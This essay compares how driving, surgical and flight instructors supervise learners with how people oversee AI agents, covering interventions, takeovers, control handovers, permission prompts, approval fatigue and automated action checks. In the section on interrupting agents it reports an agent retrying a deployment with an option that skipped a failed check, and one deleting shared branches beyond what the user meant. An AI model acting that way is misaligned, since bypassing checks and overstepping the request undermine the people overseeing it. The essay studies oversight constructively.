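# What Driving, Surgical and Flight Instructors Can Teach About Overseeing AI Agents

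## Supervising a learner and supervising an AI agent

Driving instructors, senior surgeons and flight instructors supervise people who do dangerous work before they can do it well. They have to keep everyone safe while leaving the learner enough of the work to learn from. A growing number of people now do a somewhat similar job when they give a task to an AI agent and live with the results. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. The three trades have had decades to develop their methods, and some of these may also work for overseeing AI agents. Others probably depend on traits of human learners that software doesn't share.

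### A lesson, an operation and a flight

In a German driving school, a learner was reversing into a parking space when the car began to move too fast. The parking sensor stayed silent because nothing was close enough to set it off. The instructor could have braked with his own set of pedals, but he imitated the sensor instead, hissing "sh" at shorter and shorter intervals as the car sped up, until the learner stopped and asked whether it had been too much. Schmidl (2021), in *The Driving Lesson as a Socio-Technical Situation*, describes the scene from his own video recordings and notes that the instructor could also have said "slowly" or "stop". All of these are interventions, meaning anything a supervisor does to change what the learner is doing. The strongest intervention is a takeover, in which the supervisor does the task in the learner's place.

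Who is responsible for the car during a driving lesson depends somewhat on the country. In Britain, the *National standard for driver and rider training* from DVSA, the government agency that sets driving tests, treats the supervising driver as in control of the vehicle and the learner. The instructor must therefore obey the rules of the road as if driving, which rules out alcohol and phone use, and must explain to the learner when and how the instructor may speak up or use the controls. *A longitudinal study of driving instructor guidance from an activity-oriented perspective* (Boccara, Vidal-Gomel and colleagues, 2015) reports that French instructors are legally responsible for the vehicle and can lose their accreditation over a driving offence. German law treats the instructor as the driver for some purposes. But according to *Telefonierender Fahrlehrer-Fall* (2015), a legal commentary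 on an instructor who telephoned during a lesson, that rule does not extend to the criminal provisions on dangerous and drunken driving, and an instructor is not driving if the learner is advanced and gives no cause to step in.

Surgical trainers have no equivalent of a driving instructor's second set of pedals. Bezemer, Cope and colleagues (2013) filmed in a London operating theatre for *Holding the Scalpel*. There, the trainee holds the blade, and the trainer sees from its small movements where the next cut will go and tells the trainee to carry on or change course. Trainers therefore do much of their correcting through speech, with their hands as backup. For *Intelligent Cooperation*, Sutkin, Littleton and Kanter (2017) studied more than 400 teaching moments in films of five operations. They found senior surgeons moving trainees' hands and instruments, pointing, and holding tissue out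 of the way, often with very few words.

In American hospitals, a fully qualified senior surgeon, called the attending, is answerable for the patient and supervises residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The University of California, San Francisco's *Resident Supervision Guidelines* for surgical residents make the attending ultimately responsible, but hold every physician accountable for a share of the care. The attending must directly supervise the key portions of every procedure in the operating room, but this rule doesn't specify how closely anyone must watch the rest. Attendings can allow residents this freedom partly because they are confident they can fix what goes wrong. One surgeon quoted in *Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education* (Ealing, Whereat and colleagues, 2025) had let residents do more over the years, largely because the surgeon knew how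 to "get them out of more and more trouble."

Training aircraft usually have two full sets of controls, so the instructor can fly from the other seat. On a lesson with a student, the instructor normally acts as pilot in command, the person whom American aviation rules hold directly responsible for the flight. The second set of controls does not guarantee that the instructor will prevent an accident. In October 2014, a licensed private pilot on a flight review, a periodic check with an instructor, approached the runway too low in a small Piper. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts what the two later stated. The instructor saw that the aircraft was low but expected the pilot to add power, and neither spoke nor touched the controls. The pilot had also noticed and did not react. The aircraft struck a bank of earth short of the runway.

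Two sets of controls also let two people fly at once. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), a circular from the American aviation regulator, attributes numerous accidents to misunderstandings about who had control. At Durango, Colorado, in May 2016, an instructor took over during a landing, but the other pilot interfered with the controls and the instructor could not keep the aircraft straight, according to the official finding that AOPA cites. The regulator recommends a set procedure for handing over control, and Flying, an aviation magazine, urges instructors to use it from the first lessons. While the student has control, the instructor should keep their hands off the controls. An examiner writing in AOPA's *You have the flight controls* wants instructors to look "relaxed but ready to pounce," since sharing the controls confuses the student.

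Besides rescuing the learner, a supervisor decides which parts of the task the learner attempts. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross called this scaffolding in their 1976 paper *The role of tutoring in problem solving*. In the definition that Boccara and colleagues quote from them, scaffolding consists of the adult "'controlling' those elements of the task that are initially beyond the learner's capacity." The learner can then concentrate on the elements within reach and finish a task that would have been impossible alone. In the Paris lessons that Boccara and colleagues studied, the instructors chose the route while their students learned to handle the car, and mostly went on choosing it until the last lesson. An attending surgeon does the same thing when holding tissue aside with a retractor so that a resident can cut. Scaffolding is meant to be temporary, and driving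 instructors hand over the parts of the task in a fairly regular order.

### What an AI agent does and how people oversee it

An AI agent works in a loop. Suppose a shopkeeper asks one to find out why the shop's website rejects some orders and fix the fault. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, receives the goal and a list of tools, then produces a request to use one of them, such as opening a file or running a test. Ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next request. This continues until the model produces a message that the task is done or somebody stops it. An agent with access to the shop's database can delete the orders itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

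People oversee agents in several ways, which differ mainly in when the person looks. With a permission prompt, the software pauses for a person's approval before it takes a single action. Driving instructors don't approve each turn of the wheel, but the trainer in the London operating theatre does something similar by judging a cut before the trainee makes it. That trainer has watched everything that led up to the cut, whereas someone answering a permission prompt may see little more than one line of code. After many harmless prompts, people also tend to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

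A person can also step in earlier, by reviewing the agent's plan. The agent lists the steps it will take, and the person corrects the list before approving it. Surgeons do something similar. Ealing and colleagues quote a trainee who praised a surgeon for asking the senior resident for a "plan of attack" before going into the operating room. Reviewing a plan takes little effort and can catch a wrong approach, but it does little about mistakes in carrying out a good plan.

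The third way is to watch the work and interrupt it. Supervised self-driving is the clearest case and the closest to a driving lesson. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how this works in FSD Supervised, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The driver enters a destination and the car does all of the driving. The driver remains responsible throughout and watches the road, ready to take control at once if the car hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. In one respect the driver is better placed than a driving instructor, because the steering wheel and main pedals are within reach, while an instructor relies on a spare set of pedals.

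Finally, a person can review finished work. This is the loosest of three levels of supervision in the UCSF hospital rules. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is present or follows by video link, and under indirect supervision, the senior doctor is immediately available. At the loosest level, which UCSF calls "oversight", the senior doctor reviews the case and gives feedback afterwards. Writing about AI usually uses "oversight" much more broadly. A review after the fact comes too late for the patient, but an agent can work on a copy of the shop's website, which a person can check before it replaces the original. When an agent's actions take effect immediately, as when it sends an email or makes a payment, a person can only review them afterwards, as the doctor does.

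Two engineering terms apply across these forms of supervision. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who influences most or all of a system's decisions, and "human-on-the-loop" for one who supervises a system that can usually keep working without them. A person who must approve every action is in the loop, while one who watches, ready to stop the agent, is on the loop. The same document allows for non-human supervisors, such as fixed rules or weaker but more reliable AI systems, with a person checking occasionally.

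*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as "a human activity to monitor and intervene in AI-supported tasks", typically while the system is running, with the aim of reducing risks sufficiently. To succeed, the overseer needs to be able to find out what is going on (epistemic access) and to change it (causal power), and also needs self-control and intentions that fit the role. The definition came out of a week of discussion in the summer of 2025 among researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Nobody has tested the four factors as a set, but they do separate overseers from people who only look like overseers, such as an employee who must sign off an AI system's decisions but has no authority to refuse one.

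The list does not easily explain the case of the instructor in the low-flying Piper. He knew the aircraft was low, had working controls, and presumably wanted to land safely. He may have lacked self-control, if that factor includes acting on what one already knows. If it does not, the factors make a rescue possible but do not ensure it.

Responsibility for an agent is also more divided than responsibility for a learner. A pupil in a car has one instructor, and every surgical patient at UCSF must have an identifiable attending. The European Union's AI Act splits responsibility for overseeing high-risk systems between companies, according to the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's summary at the seminar. The developer must work out suitable oversight measures, and the organisation that uses the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. The Act does not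 require private users to oversee anything. Lauber-Rönsberg left open how its duties apply to more autonomous agents.

### When a practice carries over

*HAIM-DRL* (2024), a method for training self-driving software, takes driving school as its model. A person first demonstrates, then lets the software drive and steps in when it does something dangerous or traffic gets complicated. The paper contrasts this with a more passive arrangement in which people only suggest actions or rate drives afterward. The comparison with driving school works because the software is designed to learn from the interventions. An ordinary office agent may not retain a correction the next day unless the software stores it or a developer uses it to train the model further.

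So likeness between the two jobs is a poor guide. A practice carries over from learners to agents only if the condition that makes it work with a learner also holds for the agent. Six conditions do most of the work in the three trades:

1. The supervisor is more skilled at the task than whoever is doing it, and can therefore recognise a mistake and put it right.
2. The supervisor can follow the work as it happens, closely enough to see where it is heading.
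3. Enough time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm for the supervisor to act.
4. The supervisor has an override that works, even if the one being supervised is still trying to do something else.
5. The supervisor knows the typical mistakes, and so knows where to look.
6. The learner retains the correction, so that the trouble of making it pays off the next time.

Three of the six conditions (being able to follow the work, having time and having an override) roughly match what Langer and colleagues mean by access and power. The other three come more from teaching. No practice needs all six. A takeover requires time and a working override, but it can save a landing even if the learner remembers nothing afterwards. Letting a learner make a small mistake for the sake of the lesson is pointless if the learner retains nothing. Several of an instructor's habits can therefore still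 be worth copying when an agent fails one of the conditions.

People who supervise learners rarely have to think about the conditions, because institutions meet many of them in advance. The British standard assumes instructors have mastered everything they teach. UCSF requires attendings to hold credentials in the procedure they supervise. Garages fit the extra pedals, and DVSA expects instructors to know how to check them before a lesson. No institution has done this for the shopkeeper with the faulty website, who may have turned to an agent because nobody at the shop can program.

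### How far to trust the comparison

Most of what researchers know about these supervisors comes from filming a few of them or from asking them. Boccara and colleagues analysed 36 hours of lessons with only two instructors and four learners, and they acknowledge that the method takes too many resources to use with large samples. Schmidl filmed eight lessons. The account of surgical teaching by Sutkin and colleagues is based on the five operations already mentioned. Studies of this size can show that a practice exists and how it unfolds from one second to the next, but not how common it is or whether learners would do better under a different one.

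Surgery has the larger literature, but the evidence is still limited. The review by Ealing and colleagues gathered 60 studies with 1,592 surgeons and trainees, and more than 90% of the studies used interviews or focus groups. One study interviewed only two surgeons and three trainees. What surgeons remember doing when a resident gets into difficulty may differ from what they did. The flying cases have the opposite bias because accident reports leave out the landings that an instructor saved.

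There is even less evidence on the comparison itself. Few researchers have put experienced supervisors of people in charge of machines to see whether the skill transfers. There is some reason to expect that part of it would. The Dagstuhl working group on human factors listed attention, workload, training and bias among the difficulties of overseeing AI, and called the collection "old human factors wine in a new bottle." Those difficulties concern the supervisor, who is human whether in a car or at a screen. The comparison with driving instruction is therefore stronger where it concerns the supervisor than where it depends on how the learner learns.

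## When supervisors step in and take control

A supervisor who sees something going wrong has to decide whether to intervene and how strongly. Asking a question leaves the learner in charge but may take several seconds to have any effect. Stamping on the brake works almost at once but ends the learner's attempt. Much of the skill is in choosing the mildest intervention that still leaves time for a stronger one if it fails.

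### From a question to a takeover

From weakest to strongest, interventions are roughly a question, a hint, an instruction, hands ready at the controls, partial help and a takeover. A question makes the learner look for the problem. In one of the parking lessons Schmidl filmed, the car's sensor switched to a continuous tone, and the learner kept rolling backwards for a few more centimetres. The instructor knew there was only a kerb behind them, so he didn't brake. He told her the sensor was rather sensitive and asked whether she could see that the back of the car had touched the kerb.

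With a hint, the supervisor mentions something and leaves the learner to work out what to do about it. Rauniomaa, Lehtonen and Summala (2018) studied videos of licensed drivers taking voluntary lessons. A bare remark about something on the road prompted the driver to adjust immediately. A remark that began with "I notice that" was about a habit the driver should change in future. Hints can also be silent. Schmidl describes instructors who gestured for the learner to speed up or slow down while continuing a conversation about something else.

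An instruction specifies the action to take. In the operating theatre it can be very short. Sutkin and colleagues heard surgeons rely on words like "here" and "this", which make sense only to someone looking at the same spot.

The next step up is to get ready to act without touching the controls. The FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* tells instructors to guard the controls at all times and to be especially alert when a learner first tries a difficult manoeuvre, but warns them against interrupting a learner who is progressing normally. An instructor can also guard a single control. The FAA's *Defensive Posturing*, a safety notice, mentions helicopter instructors who guard the collective, the lever that sets the rotor's lift, so that the student can practise flying on the power of one engine while both are running.

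In partial help, one step short of a takeover, the supervisor does some of the action while the learner does the rest. Surgeons move up and down this order from second to second. Sutkin and colleagues call the pattern "Intelligent Cooperation" and define it as a sequence of coordinated exchanges that complete small surgical steps while bringing out what the trainee still needs to learn. An exchange rarely goes beyond one very small step. When a trainee hesitates, the attending supplies the missing piece, such as a word or a repositioned instrument, and in doing so finds out what the trainee didn't know. Partial help is therefore a normal way to teach surgery and doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

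Driving instructors are warier of taking control. Russell (2002), in *A Strategic Approach to CPD in the Driver Training Industry*, a doctoral project on the further training of British instructors, included a booklet on dual controls. It quotes a training manual's rule that "dual controls are not an aid to teaching" and should be kept for safety. Russell had often taken on other instructors' pupils who were sure they could move off on a hill and then failed. Some said they could only do it if the instructor helped with the clutch. Others blamed the car because they had never rolled back in the previous one, and apparently didn't realise how much their instructor had been helping. A trainee whose hand a surgeon moves can feel which part of the movement was the surgeon's, but a learner driver can more easily miss the instructor pressing a pedal.

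### How often supervisors take over

The most detailed study of takeovers is a small pilot study of surgeons, *Instructional methods of attendings as exhibited during intraoperative takeovers* (Godfrey, Rosser and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recorded 25 keyhole repairs of groin hernias, in which five attendings supervised two residents, both in their fifth year of specialist training. They looked for takeovers in two parts of the operation, when the surgeon frees the hernia and when the surgeon places the mesh that covers the weak spot.

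Attendings took over in 18 of the 25 operations (72%), most often because the resident was struggling to move the operation forward. They also did so when the anatomy was unclear or when they wanted to teach a particular skill. None of these is an emergency in itself, although cutting where the anatomy is unclear could soon cause one.

Godfrey and colleagues found that how often attendings took over did not depend on the difficulty of the case or the resident's technical skill, and did not fall over a two-month rotation. Some attendings took over more often than others, and attendings did not vary their teaching techniques with the resident. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that takeovers reflect the attending's style more than the resident's needs.

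Twenty-five operations are too few to support so strong a conclusion. The study had only two residents, both well advanced in their training, so the attendings had little difference in skill to respond to, and two months is not long for a fifth-year resident to improve. The differences among attendings are easier to believe, and they imply that the number of takeovers may reflect the supervisor more than the learner.

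No comparable figures exist for driving lessons, and Russell thought nobody could ever calculate how often instructors use the dual controls. Some figures do exist for British driving tests, in which the examiner may intervene only to protect life and limb. Around 2001, examiners intervened in 10% of failed tests. They only spoke in two-thirds of those cases and took physical action in the remaining third, more than 25,000 times a year. Test candidates have usually been judged ready to pass, so beginners presumably need more help. He-Man, a firm that supplies dual controls, published Russell's booklet, which argues for making them compulsory. The finding that speaking was usually enough is somewhat more trustworthy because it does little to support that argument.

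Russell also compares new and experienced instructors. New ones tend to forget the extra pedals until it is too late, or press them too soon, which confuses the pupil and can endanger other people on the road. Experienced instructors use the pedals sparingly, because they have learned each pupil's limits and believe that every takeover sets the pupil back.

### The latest safe moment

The time a supervisor can safely wait before intervening is roughly the time left before the harm, minus the time needed to notice, decide and act, minus a margin for error.

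Suppose a learner is driving at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) towards a stop line and shows no sign of braking. If the car can slow by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 15 metres to brake to a stop (the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 13.4² ÷ 12). If the instructor takes one second to react, the car travels another 13.4 metres before the brakes come on. The instructor must therefore begin to react about 28 metres before the line, when the car is about two seconds away from it.

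A spoken prompt has to come earlier, because the learner may not respond. If the instructor says "brake" and allows two seconds for an answer, the car travels another 27 metres, and the instructor still needs 28 metres to stop it if the learner does nothing. So the prompt must come about 55 metres before the line. A learner who starts braking only at the end of the two seconds can still stop in time, with about half the force the instructor would need. If the instructor asks a question instead, and the learner needs four seconds to look, work out the answer and brake, the question must come more than 80 metres before the line.

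The distances grow quickly in worse conditions. On the slippery road in the table, the brakes work half as well.

| Conditions | Distance the car needs to stop | Instructor must start to react | Instructor must prompt the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, dry road | 15 m | 28 m before the line | 55 m before the line |
| 30 mph, slippery road | 30 m | 43 m before the line | 70 m before the line |
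| 40 mph, dry road | 27 m | 45 m before the line | 80 m before the line |

These figures include no safety margin, so an instructor who wants to stop a car's length short needs about five metres more in each case. They also apply only to an instructor who is already watching. Taking one more second to notice the problem adds another 13 metres at 30 mph.

The calculation shows why the order of strength matters, because the gentlest interventions are the first to become unusable. At 40 metres the instructor can still speak, but can no longer wait the full two seconds to see whether it works. Guarding the controls lets the instructor wait longer. A foot resting near the pedal doesn't interfere with the learner, but if it saves half a second, the instructor can let the learner go on for nearly seven metres more.

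The FAA gives flight instructors the same rule. Its handbook says they should not exceed their own ability to perceive a problem, decide what to do and physically react. When to step in therefore depends on the instructor as much as on the student. An instructor who is tired or new to the aircraft has to step in sooner, even with a student who is doing well.

### Instructors who ran out of time

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, has repeatedly faulted instructors for stepping in too late. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash at LaFayette, Georgia, in March 2025 describes one case. A pilot working towards a commercial certificate was practising the power-off 180, in which the pilot cuts the engine to idle while flying parallel to the runway, then glides round to land on or just past a chosen point. Two approaches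 had gone normally. On the third, the pilot was probably going to land short and tried to stretch the glide by raising the nose, which slows an aircraft until the wings stall and abruptly lose much of their lift.

According to the aircraft's recorded data, its left bank began to steepen at 14:30:53, and the nose began to rise two seconds later. Two seconds after that, the nose was 27 degrees up and the airspeed was 72 knots, below the 78 to 80 knots at which this type stalls in a steep turn. A second later, the aircraft had rolled 74 degrees to the right, about 80 feet above the ground. Both people on board died. The NTSB named the pilot's stall and the instructor's "inadequate remedial action" as the probable cause, and considered that the instructor should have been able to recognise the danger and intervene in time.

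He had less than five seconds, because nobody could have recovered once the aircraft had stalled at that height. If he could use only two or three of those seconds, he was in much the same position as the driving instructor 28 metres from the line. His logbook, which ended a year before the crash, showed about 24 hours in this aircraft type, while the pilot he was teaching had 311.

An instructor can save some of those seconds by deciding before takeoff when to step in. *Defensive Posturing* asks instructors how far they let a power-off 180 go before someone calls it off. If the two pilots had agreed that any attempt to stretch the glide would end the exercise, the instructor would only have had to notice the attempt and act.

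The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash at Truckee, California, in June 2021 describes an instructor who had a clearer warning. His student, who had about 23 hours of experience, was turning after take-off when the stall alarm sounded, with the aircraft banked at only 11 degrees. The alarm sounded again four seconds later at 36 degrees, and three seconds after that at 81. An automatic system that pushes back on the controls in steep banks came on for two seconds but did not stop the roll. The instructor fired the parachute that is meant to lower the whole aircraft, but they had never been more than about 500 feet above the ground. He died and the student was seriously hurt. The NTSB cited the instructor's "delayed remedial action". An instructor who waited for the second alarm would have had three seconds, rather than seven, before the bank reached 81 degrees.

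An instructor can have more time to step in and still fail to prevent a crash. Plane & Pilot's *Counting On The Instructor* recounts the crash of another Cirrus at Deltona, Florida, with an instructor aboard who had taught for about 1,300 hours. The aircraft began to spin at around 3,100 feet, and its recorded data continued for another 27 seconds. Witnesses saw the parachute come out just before the aircraft disappeared behind the trees, too late to open fully, and both pilots died. The NTSB blamed the pilot receiving instruction for letting the speed drop, and listed the instructor's inadequate supervision and both pilots' failure to use the parachute higher up as contributing factors. There was no voice recorder, so nobody knows what the pilots were doing in those 27 seconds. They may have been trying to recover from the spin, and setting a height in advance at which to stop trying and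 use the parachute might have saved them.

Supervisors can also spend too long giving verbal prompts before they take control. AOPA describes a practice emergency landing in which, according to the instructor, the student let the aircraft get too slow. The instructor told the student to recover, repeated this twice without result, and took the controls at 100 feet, too late to prevent an accident. If this account is right, the instructor should have stopped prompting and taken over sooner. The student remembered it differently. He said he had called for another attempt at 200 feet, but the instructor overruled him and told him to reach the landing site by whatever means necessary.

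### Who has the controls

A takeover also requires the learner to let go. AOPA describes a training flight in which a weight-shift aircraft, a kind of powered hang-glider, began to drift towards a windsock after take-off. The instructor said he was taking control, but the student stayed frozen on the controls. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and hit the ground. The NTSB attributed the crash to the student's failure to give up control, but the student said he had never realised the instructor was trying to take it.

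The FAA's procedure for handing over control guards against this with three spoken steps. The instructor says "You have the flight controls," the student answers "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The reply shows that the student has heard, and the repetition shows that the instructor has heard the reply. The FAA also recommends checking visually that the other person has the controls. When control returns to the instructor, the student keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls," so that someone is always flying.

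In an emergency there is no time for all this, so the instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it. That works only if the student lets go without thinking, which is why they practise the exchange from the first lessons. The handbook warns that anxious learners can be "incredibly strong" and that an instructor gains nothing by fighting one for control.

Silent help from an instructor can confuse both instructor and student about who is in control. Suppose an aircraft drifts left on its way to the runway, and the instructor presses the right rudder pedal a little without saying so. The aircraft straightens. The student may think his own correction worked, or he may feel the pedal move, assume the instructor has taken over, and relax. The instructor then feels the student's pressure on the pedals ease and can't tell which has happened. Each may now leave the flying to the other, or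 they may push against each other at the next gust. Neither has found out whether the student could have corrected the drift alone.

### Interrupting an agent and letting it resume

Something similar can happen when a person interrupts an AI agent, changes something and lets it carry on. For example, the shopkeeper with the faulty website might stop the agent, restore two deleted orders by hand and type "continue" without mentioning the change. The agent's record of the session would still show the database without those orders. Relying on that record, the agent could delete the orders again or treat their return as part of the fault.

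In a proper handover, the person would tell the agent why they stopped it, what they changed and what it may do now. Before acting again, the agent would inspect the files and state its understanding of the task, the equivalent of the student's reply. Software could automate part of this by listing everything that changed during the pause. The person should also check that the work has stopped, because a command the agent has already sent to another computer may keep running.

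Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated version of such an exchange. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent. In "auto mode", a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block, then continues the task.

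One reason for that instruction is a case that Anthropic designed auto mode to block. An agent's command to deploy new software failed a check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. It kept pursuing its goal after a signal to stop, much as a frightened student keeps hold of the controls. Claude Code therefore also goes back to asking a person to approve actions after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

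### Actions that finish before anyone can react

An instructor can take control during an action only if it lasts long enough for them to react. An AI agent's command to delete a folder may finish in a fraction of a second, so a supervisor who needs one second to react would have to intervene before it starts. Watching more closely doesn't solve this. Either something has to check the action first, or someone must be able to undo it.

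Making an action reversible delays the harm it can do. If the shop keeps a copy of its database, a deleted order does no lasting damage until someone needs the order or the copy expires, so the shopkeeper has hours to notice the deletion. Claude Code combines both approaches. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check because programmers keep earlier versions they can restore. The checking model first reviews most other actions that could change something, such as running commands or editing files elsewhere.

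In one of the incidents that led to this design, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anyone watching would have seen a plausible command that matched the request, and the branches would have been deleted before they had reason to step in.

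Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, found that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample the size of the study's, nearly a million actions, that is still about 8,000. A person can't oversee all of them by reacting quickly, but a rule that holds only these actions for approval would rarely interrupt people.

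Interrupting an agent is still useful when a mistake unfolds slowly. An agent that has misunderstood a task may spend half an hour building the wrong thing, and a person who checks its work after five minutes can save the other twenty-five.

### What experienced users of agents do

Anthropic's study gives the best view so far of when people step in. It draws on a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and on sessions from Claude Code. The researchers could follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but could not link the single actions into whole sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

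Interruptions were measured per turn, meaning a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless users changed the setting.

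New users turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users resemble Russell's experienced driving instructors, who leave the pedals alone until they need them. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

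But interventions fell in that group and rose among the wider public, and Anthropic counts both as good signs. As with the surgeons' takeovers, we can't tell from the number alone whether people stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users still leave 91 out of 100 turns alone. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, was less enthusiastic about the same figures and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

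The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could also have happened without anyone watching more carefully. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it when the prompt appears, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be refusals in another form. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later had averaged about five a day.

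The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

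Stronger evidence for habit came in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one of their permission prompts with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused, and testers were less likely to refuse the longer their session had run. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

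The experiment only partly supports the favourable reading. People who turn off the prompts give up less protection than it seems, because most of them would have approved the dangerous command anyway. But if people approve dangerous commands that are right in front of them, it is hard to assume that they notice such commands going past in an auto-approved session. Most likely, people drop a check that had stopped working and replace it with occasional monitoring of unknown quality. That quality matters a lot now, because Claude Code has run in auto mode by default for most individual and team subscribers since August 2026. The automatic check handles the dangerous commands, but it is largely up to the person to notice when the agent has misunderstood the task.

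Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Still, the high rejection rate suggests that people don't approve by reflex when they have something worth judging. To find out whether experienced users are equally alert while the agent is working, researchers could plant mistakes in auto-approved sessions and measure how many people interrupt, and how soon.

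## How supervisors foresee mistakes

A driving instructor who expects a problem notices it sooner and has more time to act. Foresight also helps supervisors decide where to look, since nobody can watch everything a learner does with equal care.

Foresight depends on knowledge of the task, of learners in general, and of the particular learner. When a learner approaches a roundabout, the driving instructor knows that a mistake there is more likely to cause a collision than one on the straight road before it. The instructor may also know that many learners watch the cars and overlook the cyclists. After ten lessons together, the instructor knows that this learner brakes late when chatting. A supervisor can have one kind of knowledge without the others. For example, a parent teaching a teenager to drive may know a great deal about the teenager and almost nothing about other learners.

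### Knowing where the task is dangerous

Expert surgeons do much of their work by habit and have to recognise when habit is no longer enough. *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) calls the switch to deliberate attention "slowing down", although the surgeon's hands may keep moving at the same speed. The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons at four teaching hospitals and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons over 29 operations and 147 hours.

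They found four forms of slowing down. In the mildest, which they call fine-tuning, the surgeon attends to a small matter and may keep chatting. In a stronger form, the surgeon drops out of the conversation to concentrate while everyone else carries on. Some surgeons go further and remove the distraction, for instance by having the music turned off. In the strongest form, the surgeon stops operating.

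*4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR* (Clark, 2010) quotes scenes the researchers recorded. In one, a fellow (a surgeon in further training after residency) had just divided a bile duct and was chatting with music on. The surgeon noticed some bleeding, fell silent and concentrated on it. The fellow kept talking, while the resident and a medical student nodded to the music. In another, a surgeon saw unusual anatomy as the fellow was cutting through the liver. He put his hand in the way to stop the fellow, then closed his eyes for a few seconds with his face to the ceiling, half-jokingly telling the researcher that he was reading "the textbook on the ceiling."

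Some of these moments are predictable. *Towards an Assessment Tool for Surgical Judgement*, a later research proposal by Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, separates the moments a surgeon identifies before the operation from those that arise during it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) describes surgeons who make a planned stop before a critical stage to make sure that the staff and everything they need are ready. A planned stop works even if the surgeon's attention has wandered, as long as someone remembers the plan. Similarly, the flight instructor decides before takeoff how far to let a practice glide go.

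Moulton and her colleagues call it drifting when a surgeon fails to make the switch. In one operation, the surgeon had found an artery in an unusual place and carefully freed it. Half an hour later, while chatting through a routine stage, the surgeon forgot about the artery and tied it off together with the bile duct, despite having known where the danger was. Another surgeon, whom Clark also quotes, said that bile duct injuries "always happen in easy gall bladders".

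That may reflect what surgeons remember more than the actual risk. If most gall bladder operations are easy, most injuries could happen in easy ones even if each easy operation is safer than a hard one. Moulton's team also note that an error is often the only sign that a surgeon was drifting, so they couldn't count the times a surgeon drifted and nothing went wrong. Their study therefore can't measure how dangerous drifting is. It does show that good surgeons drift, because the researchers had picked surgeons with a reputation for judgement, many of whom firmly denied ever operating on autopilot.

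Experts also disagree about which moments are dangerous. St-Martin showed edited videos of gall bladder operations to ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250, and asked them to think aloud. He had hoped to find moments that worried all of them, which teachers could use to train and test others. The surgeons agreed on some, but the main finding was how much they differed. According to Moulton and colleagues, experts tend to notice the same cues but draw different conclusions from them. This would help explain why some of the attendings in the hernia study took over much more often than others.

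### Keeping control of someone else's operation

All this gets harder when a trainee is holding the instruments. In another paper by Moulton's team, *Operating from the Other Side of the Table*, surgeons said they needed to feel in control of the operation however little of it they did with their own hands. Ealing and colleagues summarise the arrangement as "direct control" for the trainee, on condition that the surgeon keeps "overall control".

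When a critical moment arrives, the surgeon and trainee negotiate over who does what, and the surgeon assesses the trainee as they do. The surgeon may urge the trainee to slow down, or take the instruments for a few minutes and then hand them back. The researchers also observed "bargaining", in which a trainee who has prepared for the case gets to do more of it.

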